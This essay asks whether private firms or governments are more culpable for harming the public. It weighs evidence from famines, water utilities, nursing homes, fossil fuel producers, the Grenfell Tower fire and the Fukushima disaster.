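The best-known evidence that political checks save lives concerns famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) claims that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He argues that famines are easy to prevent because a government can create jobs that give the poorest people money for food. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make such an effort". India had famines until the end of British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943, but avoided one in 1973 despite a severe drought. In China, nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, and the government kept its disastrous policies for three years because there was no opposition or free press to challenge them.

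Sen points out on OUPblog that a famine usually threatens less than 10 per cent of the population, too few to decide most elections. He argues that elections can still protect them because public discussion makes other people care. Suppose that 4 per cent of voters face starvation and will desert a government that does nothing, while the taxes needed to feed them would drive away another 6 per cent. The government loses fewer votes by letting them starve. But if newspaper reports disgust a further 5 per cent of voters enough to desert it for doing nothing, it would lose 9 per cent through inaction and so does better by providing food.

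Plümper and Neumayer (2007) analyse this trade-off in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* and conclude that democracies can sometimes let people die. They tested this on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000, and found that democracies had fewer famine deaths but still had some. Their main example is the Indian state of Bihar, where unreliable official records suggest about 50,000 extra deaths in 1966 and 175,000 in 1967. The state government refused to declare a famine before an election, and its successor declared one only after winning. The central government was slow to help, and most of the food that eventually arrived came from the United States.

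Malawi is another exception. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, notes that it had a famine despite competitive politics and a free press. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, Alex de Waal finds that very few famines happened in countries rated above their regional average for freedom of expression. In most of the exceptions, the state was too weak to act or the famine struck a targeted minority. He counts Israel's targeting of Gaza, whose people have no vote in Israel, among these exceptions.

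De Waal's comparison doesn't separate the effect of censorship from those of war and poverty, which often accompany censorship and also cause famines. But together with Plümper and Neumayer's results, it gives good support to a weaker version of Sen's claim, that political checks make mass starvation much less likely for people whom voters or the press care about. That supports C2 for democracies but not for dictatorships.

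Sen calls famine the easiest case to analyse. Starvation is sudden and visible, and newspapers can photograph it. Elections, like a company's fear for its reputation, are likely to work much less well against slow and scattered harms.

### Do voters punish the right things?

Elections give politicians less reason to prevent harm if voters punish governments for bad luck. Achen and Bartels (2004) argued in *Blind Retrospection* that voters regularly do this, for example after droughts, floods and shark attacks. Their most famous case is the 1916 shark attacks off New Jersey, which they think reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote in beach towns.

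Later evidence has weakened this claim. Critics compared every fatal shark attack in American history with presidential results by county and found no systematic effect. Graham and colleagues repeated earlier studies of droughts and floods, tornadoes and college football games, with mixed results. After others reanalysed the football data, *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, in The Journal of Politics, found little compelling evidence of any such effect. Graham and colleagues replied in *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023) that the evidence is weaker than it once seemed but the critics overstate their case. Müller and Kneafsey (2023), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, compared almost a century of Irish elections with results in Gaelic football and hurling and found no link with support for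 incumbents.

Whether the shark attacks gave people good reason to judge the government is still disputed. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) notes that the attacks hurt tourism. People who lost income might reasonably have judged the government on its response, even though it could not control the sharks.

More worryingly, voters may reward the wrong kind of help. Data on American disasters suggest that they reward the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Voters may find it hard to tell whether preparation works. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes newer research suggesting that voters value preparation more than legislators assume.

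Election results are poor evidence of a government's guilt because voters choose between whole programmes. A government can lose over taxes after handling a flood well, or win after poisoning a little-known town.

### Who bears the penalty?

When a court punishes an organisation, other people pay. Suppose a city of 100,000 people owes $20,000 to each of the 5,000 residents its water made ill. If all residents split the $100 million bill equally, each pays $1,000, leaving each victim with $19,000. If everyone had fallen ill and shared the same $100 million, each would receive $1,000 and pay $1,000. Compensation from a company doesn't usually cancel out this way, because most of its shareholders live elsewhere. But if the company is a monopoly and can raise its charges, its customers may also pay for their own compensation.

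Investors can leave much more easily than citizens. A shareholder can sell in a minute, while a resident may have to give up a home and a job, and someone leaving a country needs another country to admit them. This seems to make it fairer to make shareholders pay, but it also lets people who profited avoid paying by selling early. Someone who owned DuPont shares in the 1980s and sold them before the PFOA scandal kept the gains, and later buyers bore the loss. Similarly, taxpayers can end up paying for what a government did before they were born.

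Influence varies more among shareholders and among voters than it does between the two groups. A founder with most of the votes can control a company, but a teacher whose pension fund holds a few of its shares has even less say in it than a voter has in a city. Shareholders benefit from a company's savings in proportion to their holdings. Citizens may benefit from a city's savings through lower bills, though those who fall ill as a result lose far more than they gain.

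### Do citizens share their state's guilt?

Collins and Lawford-Smith describe a possible "culpability gap", in which a state is culpable for much more than its citizens are. Some philosophers try to close it by arguing that citizens are complicit even if they contribute very little. Others single out particular citizens. Saba Bazargan, for instance, argues that soldiers are culpable through complicity in their state's unjust wars.

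Other arguments rest on authorisation, since a state may have authority to act on its citizens' behalf, or on the benefits citizens receive. In Collins and Lawford-Smith's survey, these arguments support a duty to repair the harm, but not guilt for it. That seems right, since a child who enjoyed cheaper water because the city skipped treatment has benefited from a wrong but isn't guilty of it. Collins and Lawford-Smith report that philosophers largely agree that citizens have some duties to repair harm, but disagree about whether ordinary citizens are culpable.

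The case against shared guilt is that most citizens never chose their state, must pay its taxes, often don't know what it is doing, and can't change its policy alone. But being unable to change a policy alone doesn't always excuse a citizen. Suppose a town votes by 60,000 to 40,000 to send contaminated water to its neighbours, knowing the harm it will do. No single vote decided the result, but each yes vote was a necessary part of some group of 50,001 that could have carried it, which is enough for responsibility under List's suggested test. The yes voters are culpable, but the 40,000 who voted no are not, unless they helped in some other way.

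General elections are harder to judge, because a vote for a party is a vote for its whole programme. Someone may be justified in voting for a party that supports an unjust war if they back it for its health policy and accept the war only reluctantly, because the other party is worse. Voters who back the party because of the war don't have that justification. Most citizens of a dictatorship have a much better excuse, because they have no vote that matters and may risk prison by objecting.

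The same test applies to investors. A pension saver who has never heard of the water company isn't guilty of poisoning anyone. But an investor who learns of the contamination and keeps quiet to protect the dividend has less excuse than a citizen who pays taxes to the guilty city, because nobody makes the investor own the shares. An investor who could have warned people but only sold the shares is still to blame.

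### From weak checks to guilt

Suppose two cities have equally dangerous water and both hide the test results. An inspector visits the first city every month, while nobody has inspected the second in ten years. A family deciding where to live has good reason to distrust the second city more, but its managers aren't guiltier merely because nobody was watching them. If anything, the first city's managers showed more determination to do wrong, since they had to deceive an inspector.

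So even if C2 and C3 were entirely true, they would give people a reason to trust governments more than firms, but would not make a firm's harmful act worse than a government's.

Accountability can still affect guilt indirectly. It spreads information, so officials who face a free press find it harder to plead ignorance of a famine. A dictator who has jailed everyone likely to report hunger can't plead ignorance either, because he is to blame for not knowing. Weak checks can also create a duty to take more care. A pharmacist who works alone should check each dose twice, because nobody else will catch a mistake. Likewise, a weapons agency that works in secret, or a company with the only data on its chemical, has to look harder for signs of harm than an organisation whose work outsiders can test.

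Evading a check is worse than lacking one when the check would have protected people. A mayor who hides an affair from voters also evades a check, but this doesn't make anyone ill. If Bihar's state government delayed declaring a famine to avoid losing votes, it further wronged the people who needed food. Both water utilities are guilty of this harmful kind of evasion, since their customers would have stopped drinking the water if they had known.

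Voters can't authorise officials to poison other people, so their approval doesn't make an official less guilty of it. Approval matters more when it amounts to consent from the people at risk. If a town's adults all understood that cheaper water treatment carried a small risk of stomach illness and agreed to accept it, an adult who fell ill would have little complaint against the officials. The officials would still have to protect the town's children, who drink the same water and can't consent.

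## Do privately owned organisations harm the public more than government-owned ones?

We need evidence from real utilities, prisons and hospitals to tell which kind of owner is more likely to harm people, since the two imaginary water utilities can't settle that. The evidence differs between services, partly because some harms are much easier to forbid in a contract than others.

### What a contract leaves out

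Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. A contract to run a prison can state how many meals the inmates get, but it can't describe every situation in which a guard may use force, or require guards to have good judgement. Hart and colleagues call such quality "noncontractible", meaning that the government and the contractor can both see it but neither could prove it in court.

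In their model, one manager runs the prison and can put effort into two things. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e) to the public. Effort i goes into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after paying for the improvement. Each unit of effort costs the manager one dollar, so the best levels for society are those at which the last unit brings in exactly one dollar of benefit:

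c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving and loses nothing when quality falls. Improving quality earns the owner nothing unless the government agrees to pay more, and the model assumes that the two sides then split the gain equally. The owner therefore chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

The lost quality, b, has dropped out, because the owner bears none of it.

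A public manager needs the government's approval for either change, so lost quality counts. But the manager gets at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry it out. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gain that depends on keeping this particular manager:

(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The private owner therefore cuts costs too much, while the public manager puts too little effort into both tasks. In this model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower.

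The answer can depend on the service, as the invented figures below illustrate in millions of dollars. Both services have c(e) = 4√e and λ = ½. In the first, cutting costs does no damage and quality can improve, with β(i) = 4√i. In the second, every dollar saved costs the public 80 cents in lost quality, and quality cannot improve.

| Service and owner | Costs saved | Quality lost | Quality gained | Effort | Net gain |
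|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service, private | 8.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| First service, public | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Second service, private | 8.00 | 6.40 | 0 | 4.00 | −2.40 |
| Second service, public | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Public provision is better when the harm from cutting costs is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality has little room to improve or public employees have about as much reason to improve it as a contractor would. Hart and colleagues think prisons resemble this case, especially maximum-security prisons, while refuse collection is better suited to private contractors. They also favour private weapons makers, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform.

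Their evidence on prisons suggests that private ones do more harm, but it is thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators played this down because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. In New Jersey, a company called ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre with a very low bid. The contract specified what kind of staff to hire, but ESMOR hired people whose previous job was guarding goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

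ESMOR also broke its contract by giving its guards too little training, and the immigration service did little about it. The basic model leaves out such failures because it assumes that the government serves the public and enforces its contracts. When Hart and colleagues relax this assumption, a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a prison than a warden will pay for a job, while a politician who needs the support of public-sector unions privatises too little.

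The model also fits the water utilities poorly. It assumes that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, but the water company saved $10 million and caused $100 million of harm by doing so. It also assumes that the government can see quality falling, but both utilities hid their laboratory results. A law or contract can also specify how much of a contaminant water may contain, so the model gives less reason to fear a private water company than a private prison, as long as somebody tests the water and enforces the limits.

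### When governments break environmental law

Regulators struggle to control public bodies as well as private companies. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that public bodies have more reason than companies to break environmental rules. A company can usually pass the cost of complying on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges, and those politicians may lose votes for doing so.

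Public bodies also have less to lose from breaking the rules. The public that the regulator is supposed to protect ends up paying any fine, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close an essential service. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly shut down the Navy. Public bodies have political allies too. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, it obtained an exemption through legislation.

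Konisky and Teodoro predicted that public bodies would break the rules more often than private ones and that regulators would punish them less. They tested this on two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (346 public) and 1,009 hospitals (186 public). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities (480 private) that each served at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for the state, the year, past violations, local conditions such as poverty and unemployment, and features of the facility such as its size or source of water.

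| Violation | Extra violations by public bodies | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules during a year | 1 percentage point | 9% more |
| Serious breach of the air rules during a year | 1 percentage point | 20% more |
| Health violations of the water rules per year | 0.02 | 14% more |
| Monitoring violations of the water rules per year | 0.18 | 29% more |

The percentages in the last column are relative differences, which make the gaps look larger than they are. Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals commit a serious breach each year, so "20 per cent more" means roughly one extra facility in a hundred. The water utilities average 0.15 health violations a year. At the rate in the table, a public utility would commit one more health violation every fifty years than a similar private one.

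The gap in monitoring violations is larger. A utility commits one when, for example, it takes too few samples or reports its results late. These violations don't themselves make anyone ill, but a utility that doesn't test its water can't find out whether it is dangerous. Konisky and Teodoro regard them as better evidence about management than health violations, which may result from river pollution outside the utility's control.

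The evidence on punishment is less consistent. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about as likely as private ones to face some sanction, but about 20 per cent less likely to face a financial penalty, a difference of about 5 percentage points. Regulators were 3 percentage points less likely to take formal action against a public water utility that broke the rules than against a private one, but that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro still treat it as support for their argument because their data cover nearly every utility of this size, but chance could easily have produced it.

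Konisky and Teodoro compare publicly and privately owned facilities instead of following facilities that change owners, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could explain the results. When they extended the air analysis to all large polluters, public bodies still had more violations, but the difference was no longer significant. The records include only violations that regulators found and reported. If regulators overlook more violations by public bodies, the real gap is larger.

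### Does selling a waterworks make the water safer?

Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, studied every community water system in the United States from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership generally makes no difference to compliance. In a working paper, they suggested that without competition, ownership may "simply not matter much". Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's analysis does contain several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly agree with their own results after allowing for differences in method.

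Part of the disagreement may come from system size, since Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* finds that private systems generally do worse than public ones, especially at following procedures, but that the gap gradually disappears as systems get larger. *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* (Fu, Liu and Swallow, 2020) reports that public systems commit more health violations but fewer monitoring and reporting violations. The monitoring result is the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found.

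A system that has always been private may differ from a public one in many ways besides its owner. *Privatization and Quality* (Sorensen Montoya, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing municipal systems that private companies bought in four states with similar systems that stayed public, over time. After a sale, systems had about 1.4 fewer violations than they would have had otherwise. An index of regulated contaminants fell by 20 per cent, and an index of those that pose an immediate threat to health fell by 30 per cent. The contaminant results are especially useful because they don't depend on whether a regulator recorded a violation.

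This is the best American evidence for a council considering a sale, but it may not apply to every waterworks. The average system in the sample had only 1.17 violations, less than the estimated improvement, so the systems councils sold had probably been in unusually poor condition. Regulators also let the private companies earn a return on the equipment they install, which gives these companies a reason to invest that an unregulated company would lack. Customers may pay for the improvement, since Sorensen Montoya finds that private systems tend to charge more and are less affordable for poor households.

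The best-known study of water privatisation, *Water for Life* by Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky, covers Argentina, where companies took over the water supply in about 30 per cent of municipalities during the 1990s. It compared changes in child mortality in those places with changes elsewhere, using data on 165,542 child deaths. Child mortality fell by 8 per cent where companies took over, and by 26 per cent in the poorest areas. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell, but deaths from causes unrelated to water did not, so it is unlikely that the privatised towns were just getting healthier for other reasons.

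Marginal Revolution's *Water of Life* (2005) notes that water is, in theory, hard to privatise well because it is a natural monopoly. Sorensen Montoya attributes the gains in Argentina largely to wider access to water. A company that earns money from each household it connects has a financial reason to lay pipes to a poor district. Children benefit even if the company cares nothing about them, which is how Chomsky thought firms usually do good. But the result also shows that the government utilities had left children exposed to diseases that a different operator could prevent.

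### Nursing homes and hospitals

For-profit ownership has a worse record in nursing homes. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied American homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually sell them within three to seven years. The data cover 1,674 of these homes and 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

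A simple comparison before and after the purchases shows deaths rising by about 2 per cent. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how close each patient lived to a home owned by private equity. This distance strongly predicts whether a patient goes there but has no apparent connection with how ill the patient is. By this method, going to such a home raises the risk of dying during the stay or within 90 days of leaving by 11 per cent. About one patient in six dies in that period, so the increase amounts to nearly two extra deaths per hundred patients.

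After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the hours worked by nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, fell by 3 per cent, and spending on interest more than tripled. One such firm, Carlyle, bought the HCR ManorCare chain for about $6.3 billion in 2007 and sold its buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain then had to pay rent on homes it had previously owned, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

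Every home in the study was run for profit, so the results don't compare private homes with public ones. They do show that the strength of the profit motive matters as well as its presence. Private equity managers typically receive a fifth of the profits and expect to leave within a few years, so they resemble Olson's roving bandit more than an owner who plans to stay. Patients also struggle to protect themselves, because many are frail and find it hard to judge the quality of care before they arrive.

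*Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates* (Goodair and Reeves, 2022) analysed records of £204 billion in spending by 173 regional health boards in England between 2013 and 2020, as the National Health Service paid companies to provide more of its care. When a board increased the share of its budget going to for-profit companies by one percentage point, deaths from treatable causes rose by 0.38 per cent the following year. The growth in outsourcing was associated with an estimated 557 additional deaths (95 per cent confidence interval 153 to 961).

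Two checks support the idea that worse care was responsible. Only outsourcing to health-care companies was associated with more deaths, and outsourcing had no significant link with deaths that depend more on public health measures than on treatment. But Goodair and Reeves warn that the relationship may not be causal, and they had no data on which services the companies provided. *‘Two sides of the same coin’?*, a later study of the same period, finds that the link appears separate from the effects of cuts in public spending.

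The people who died may have been patients at public hospitals rather than the companies' own patients. If companies take the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to public hospitals that get no extra money, the public hospitals' death rates will rise. Comparing individual hospitals would then make the companies look good even though they had made the whole system worse.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate* cites a Spanish study in which heart bypass patients were less likely to die in outsourced hospitals than in publicly managed ones, after adjusting for how ill they were. In Sweden, more outsourcing of primary care was associated with fewer avoidable hospital admissions nationally, but regions with more outsourced care had more avoidable admissions.

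The model by Hart and colleagues helps explain these results. Private owners do comparatively well at supplying water, where laws limit more than 90 contaminants and laboratories can check for them, but badly at running nursing homes, where a contract can't specify patience or attention and the patient may be unable to complain. But the American data also show that a public utility can neglect the water tests needed to enforce those limits.

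### When the state sells the harmful product

These studies mostly concern services that people need, but governments also own companies whose products do great harm. InfluenceMap's *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update* traces carbon dioxide emissions to the 166 largest active producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. The state-owned companies account for more than twice the emissions of the investor-owned ones.

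| Producer | Share of global fossil fuel and cement CO₂ in 2024 | Share of the historical total |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| Investor-owned companies | 23.7% | 24.1% |
| States producing directly, mainly coal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The ten largest emitters in 2024, led by Saudi Aramco, Coal India and China's CHN Energy, were all wholly or mostly state-owned. ExxonMobil, the largest investor-owned emitter, ranked thirteenth. Most state-owned companies increased their emissions that year, while most investor-owned companies reduced theirs.

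These figures don't show that state ownership causes pollution. Governments own much of the world's oil and coal, and demand has grown fastest in countries where they do. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, so the list ranks companies mainly by how much they sell. If a government closed its coal mine and its power stations imported the same amount of coal instead, it would move down the list without helping the climate.

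But the figures do undermine one use of premise C1. If ExxonMobil sold oil despite the damage because of a profit motive that governments lack, Saudi Aramco should behave differently. But a government that owns an oil company has much the same interest in selling oil as any other owner. Like the water company, it also bears little of the harm it causes, because most of the climate damage falls on foreigners.

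A state can also use powers on its company's behalf that no private owner has. At the UN climate conference COP30 in November 2025, an EU-led coalition of more than 80 countries proposed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. Gilliver (2026) reports that many of the most polluting state-owned firms blocked it. InfluenceMap attributes the opposition to governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and India. The Saudi government, which is Saudi Aramco's main shareholder, took part in the negotiations itself, while an investor-owned company has to lobby a government for this kind of help.

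Tobacco is a harder case for defenders of government because most of the harm is to the government's own citizens. China's state monopoly, the China National Tobacco Corporation, makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes and sells nearly all of them to Chinese smokers. The World Health Organization attributes more than a million deaths a year in China to tobacco. The corporation shares its leadership with the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the industry.

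A government that looked only at its budget could easily decide to keep selling cigarettes, even though a ruler with an encompassing interest should want these smokers to live because they pay taxes. Suppose the state collects $500 a year from a smoker in cigarette taxes and profits for forty years, or $20,000 in total, and the smoker then dies at 68 instead of 78. The ten lost years would have been years of retirement, when the smoker would have paid little tax and drawn a pension. Medical bills and deaths at younger ages reduce the state's gain.

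Unlike a private company, the Chinese government could shrink its tobacco business without risking a lawsuit from investors or a hostile takeover, so it has less excuse for continuing. Its authority over the smokers also arguably makes selling them cigarettes worse than it would be for an ordinary company.

### Counting the dead

People trying to settle the whole dispute often compare total deaths. The usual figure for governments is the political scientist R. J. Rummel's final estimate of about 262 million deaths in the twentieth century from "democide", his word for murder by governments. He included genocide, massacres, deadly forced labour and some famines, but not soldiers killed in battle. The WHO's European office reported in 2024 that four commercial products (tobacco, ultra-processed food, fossil fuels and alcohol) cause about 19 million deaths a year, roughly a third of all deaths.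 At that rate, they would cause more deaths in fourteen years than Rummel counted for the whole century.

The two figures come from very different methods. Rummel gathered published estimates for each regime and chose a number between the lowest and the highest, so his result depends heavily on the quality of those estimates. Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives, for example, generally give much lower figures than Rummel's 62 million for the Soviet Union.

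Nobody counts deaths from tobacco one at a time either. Researchers estimate what fraction of deaths from a disease would not have occurred without the product. If a share p of the population uses it, and users are R times as likely to die of the disease, that fraction is

p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

If 30 per cent of people smoke and smoking doubles the risk of a fatal heart attack, researchers would attribute 0.3/1.3, or about 23 per cent, of fatal heart attacks to smoking, without knowing which ones. Many of these people would have died of something else a few years later, whereas a massacre kills children who had most of their lives ahead of them. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would narrow the gap.

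The categories also overlap. The million or more Chinese deaths from tobacco count as commercial, although a state sold the cigarettes. Auschwitz prisoners who died as slave labourers for the chemical company IG Farben count as victims of the German government. Rummel's total includes some 50 million deaths under colonial rule, among them deaths in King Leopold's Congo, where private companies with concessions took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber. Reclassifying such deaths could change the totals by tens of millions.

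The commercial figure is an especially poor guide to culpability. It includes the deaths of people who understood and accepted the risks of drinking. It also includes deaths from coal smoke without subtracting the lives coal saved in winter, and it doesn't distinguish between a company that hid its research and one that published everything it knew.

Rummel's figure is closer to a measure of guilt, because it is meant to include only deaths for which a government was to blame. But it depends on Rummel's own judgement of blame, so it is useless as independent evidence of guilt. He at first left out the Chinese famine of 1958–61 because he believed that Mao's government had not intended it. In 2005 he added 38 million deaths from the famine, solely because he had become persuaded that Mao knew people were starving and let it continue.

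A fair comparison would apply the same standard to companies and governments. Counting only knowing or reckless killing would exclude most of the 19 million deaths a year, though not those caused by companies that concealed what they knew. Counting every death that an organisation helped to cause would also make governments responsible for deaths in wars, and for the deaths of smokers and drinkers they could have protected with stricter laws. Many deaths would then be counted against both companies and governments.

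## How should blame be divided when a firm and a government both contributed?

Many deaths count against both firms and governments because it took both to cause them. For example, a company may sell a dangerous product that officials approved without looking at the evidence, or run a dangerous plant that the government owns or fails to inspect. Afterwards, each tends to defend itself by blaming the other.

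### Blame is not a fixed sum

Suppose a government inspector finds out that a water company is hiding its laboratory results, and does nothing because an investigation would be a lot of work. The inspector is now culpable too, but the company is no less culpable than before, since what it knew and did hasn't changed. If the two had to share a fixed amount of blame, the inspector's inaction would reduce the company's guilt.

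The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes an example by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they shared a fixed amount of responsibility, each could reduce their share by inviting more friends to push. Zimmerman concludes that everyone who takes part is normally fully responsible. The philosopher Larry May thinks a person's responsibility depends on how much they contributed, which doesn't require a fixed total either. May's view suits firms and regulators better, because a company that pumps out bad water and an inspector who ignores it have done quite different things.

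Causal contributions don't add up to a fixed total either. If 1,000 people fall ill, and the company and the inspector could each have prevented every case, then each made a difference of 1,000 illnesses, for a total of 2,000. If ten people push a boulder that five could have moved, the total is zero, because the boulder would still have moved if any one of them hadn't pushed.

One party's conduct can reduce another's guilt by changing what the other knew or could do. If a government inspector tests a company's water carelessly and certifies it as safe, the company has an excuse as long as it has no reason to doubt the certificate. The inspector may have an excuse if the company swaps the samples for bottled water.

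Compensation does have to be divided, because whatever one party pays reduces what the other owes. Suppose the illness costs the victims $100 million. A court assigns 70 per cent of this to the company and 30 per cent to the government, but the company has only $20 million left.

| Legal rule | Company pays ($ million) | Government pays ($ million) | Victims' unpaid losses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
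| Each pays only its own share | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Victims can collect the whole sum from either | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| The government is immune | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Under the second rule, the government pays four-fifths of the compensation because it has the money, not because it is guiltier than the company.

### What the Grenfell inquiry found

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick published its final report in September 2024.

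The inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, asked the companies and public bodies involved not to engage in "a merry-go-round of buck-passing". In 2020, he complained that they had done so anyway. The inquiry later criticised nearly all of them.

The Grenfell inquiry's harshest findings were about three manufacturers. The International Bar Association quotes its description of "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes". Arconic, which made the panels, had test results showing that they burned much worse when folded into box shapes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger from 2005. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a fire test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards that it left out of its marketing. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation,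 relied for years on a test that did not justify its claims.

The inquiry considered the firms that designed and carried out the refurbishment careless rather than dishonest. Each thought that somebody else was responsible for checking that the materials were safe. The council's building inspectors failed to catch the mistake. The inquiry also said that the council and the tenant management organisation that ran its housing had shown "persistent indifference to fire safety".

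Central government had known about the danger for much longer. In a 2001 test for the government, panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but the government neither published the result nor tightened its rules. After a 2009 fire killed six people in Lakanal House, another London tower, a coroner asked the housing ministry to review its fire safety guidance. The ministry had not done so when Grenfell burned. The inquiry found that the ministry was so committed to deregulation that it ignored or delayed even matters of life and death.

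| Kind of fault | Who committed it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan | Hid or misrepresented the results of fire tests |
| Negligence | The architect Studio E, the contractors Rydon and Harley, the fire consultant Exova, and the council's building inspectors | Failed to check that the materials were safe on a tall building |
| Ignored warnings | The housing ministry and the tenant management organisation | Left known dangers uncorrected for years |
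| Failure to regulate | The housing ministry, and two private testing and certification bodies | Left misleading guidance in force, and let manufacturers obtain misleading reports and certificates |

The public and private faults overlapped. The council's inspectors and the private architects were negligent in much the same way, and the certifiers who failed to stop the manufacturers were also private bodies.

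Deception is normally the most serious of these faults, because the deceiver knows about a danger and makes it harder for others to prevent. Being deceived partly excuses the architects and contractors, though the inquiry thought competent professionals would have discovered the problem. The ministry has much less of an excuse, because its own test in 2001 had shown that such panels burn.

Kingspan's case shows why the seriousness of a wrong should be judged separately from its effects. Kingspan's dishonesty was similar to Celotex's, but its insulation played at most a small part in the fire. It can deserve severe blame for deceiving its customers without deserving as much for the 72 deaths.

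Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled anyone. The inquiry had no power to rule on civil or criminal liability. About 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents had already settled civil claims against a group of companies and public bodies in 2023, for a reported £150 million.

The criminal investigation has taken longer. Police sent prosecutors evidence on 54 individuals and 20 organisations on 30 September 2026, according to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*. The possible offences include corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the housing ministry and the council among the organisations. Prosecutors have promised to decide on charges before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. Law360's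 *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that lawyers expect cases to be hard to build because of the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility.

The law may also treat the ministry more leniently than the companies. Britain's corporate manslaughter law applies to government departments, but it excludes public policy decisions and limits liability for official inspections. If prosecutors charge manufacturers but not the ministry, this exclusion could be the reason.

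### Fukushima, where the operator pays and the state does not

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its power. Three reactors overheated and released radioactive material. About 470,000 people had to leave their homes because of the disaster, and thousands later sued both the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, and the state.

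They argued that both the government and TEPCO had been warned. In July 2002, a government earthquake committee estimated a 20 per cent chance that a major tsunami-causing earthquake would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench within thirty years. In 2008, a TEPCO affiliate used that assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant, whose main buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO considered possible defences, but decided to take no immediate action and to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment further.

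Japan's lower courts disagreed about whether the state shared liability with TEPCO for the Fukushima nuclear disaster. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 12 of their first 23 rulings found both the state and TEPCO negligent, while the other 11 ordered only TEPCO to pay. In June 2022, the Supreme Court decided four cases involving about 3,700 people and held that the state was not liable. Courthouse News reports that the decision reversed three of the four high-court rulings.

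The majority's argument in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) is about causation. If the industry minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, because Japanese nuclear plants then relied on keeping water off the site altogether. It would have designed the wall for the estimated tsunami, and the real one was much worse.

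| | Estimated tsunami | Tsunami of March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami magnitude | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Depth of water near the main buildings | About 2.6 m or less | Up to about 5.5 m |
| Side from which water came over the site | Southeast | East and southeast |

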